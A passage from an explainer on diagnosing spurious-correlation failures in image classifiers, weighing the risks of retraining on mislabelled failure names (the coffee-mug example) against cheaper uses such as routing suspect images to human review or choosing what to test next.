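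"Mugs of coffee" is the more dangerous mistake, because it would probably pass the test. The classifier would get about ten of the 40 photos wrong, since most of them show the interior, and the purchase would bring in 600 useful photos. But the 3DB experiments suggested that a network of this kind already uses coffee as a sign that an object is a mug. A thousand more photos of full mugs would strengthen that link and could make empty mugs harder to recognise, much as in the UrbanCars experiments. The developer would have to check accuracy on empty mugs before and after the repair to notice this.

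Trying a repair without naming the failure takes comparatively little work. Just Train Twice needs no new training photos, only a second round of training and a small validation set with group labels. The repairs based on failure directions produced modest gains, and generating images from the hard captions lowered overall accuracy.

### Uses that need less certainty

A developer who doesn't trust a name enough to retrain the classifier can still use it to decide which answers a person should check. In the mug example, a person who reviewed every interior photo would check 10% of the photos and catch 40 of the 85 errors. This can work even if the name doesn't identify the cause. In the earlier example where snow merely accompanied small objects, reviewing the snow photos would catch 41 of every 55 errors, as long as snow and small objects kept occurring together.

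Reviewing the affected images works only if someone can recognise them when they arrive and there are few enough to review. For collapsed lungs, the detector does poorly on patients without a drain, who include nearly everyone a hospital would want to screen. The hospital would do better not to use the detector for screening, and it can decide that without knowing whether the detector relies on the drain itself or on something that accompanies it.

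A name can also help a developer choose what to test next, and even weaker evidence can be enough for that purpose. A hypothesis with only a one-in-three chance of being right is worth testing with 40 photos, because the test uses 4% of the mug budget and a wrong guess leaves the classifier unchanged.
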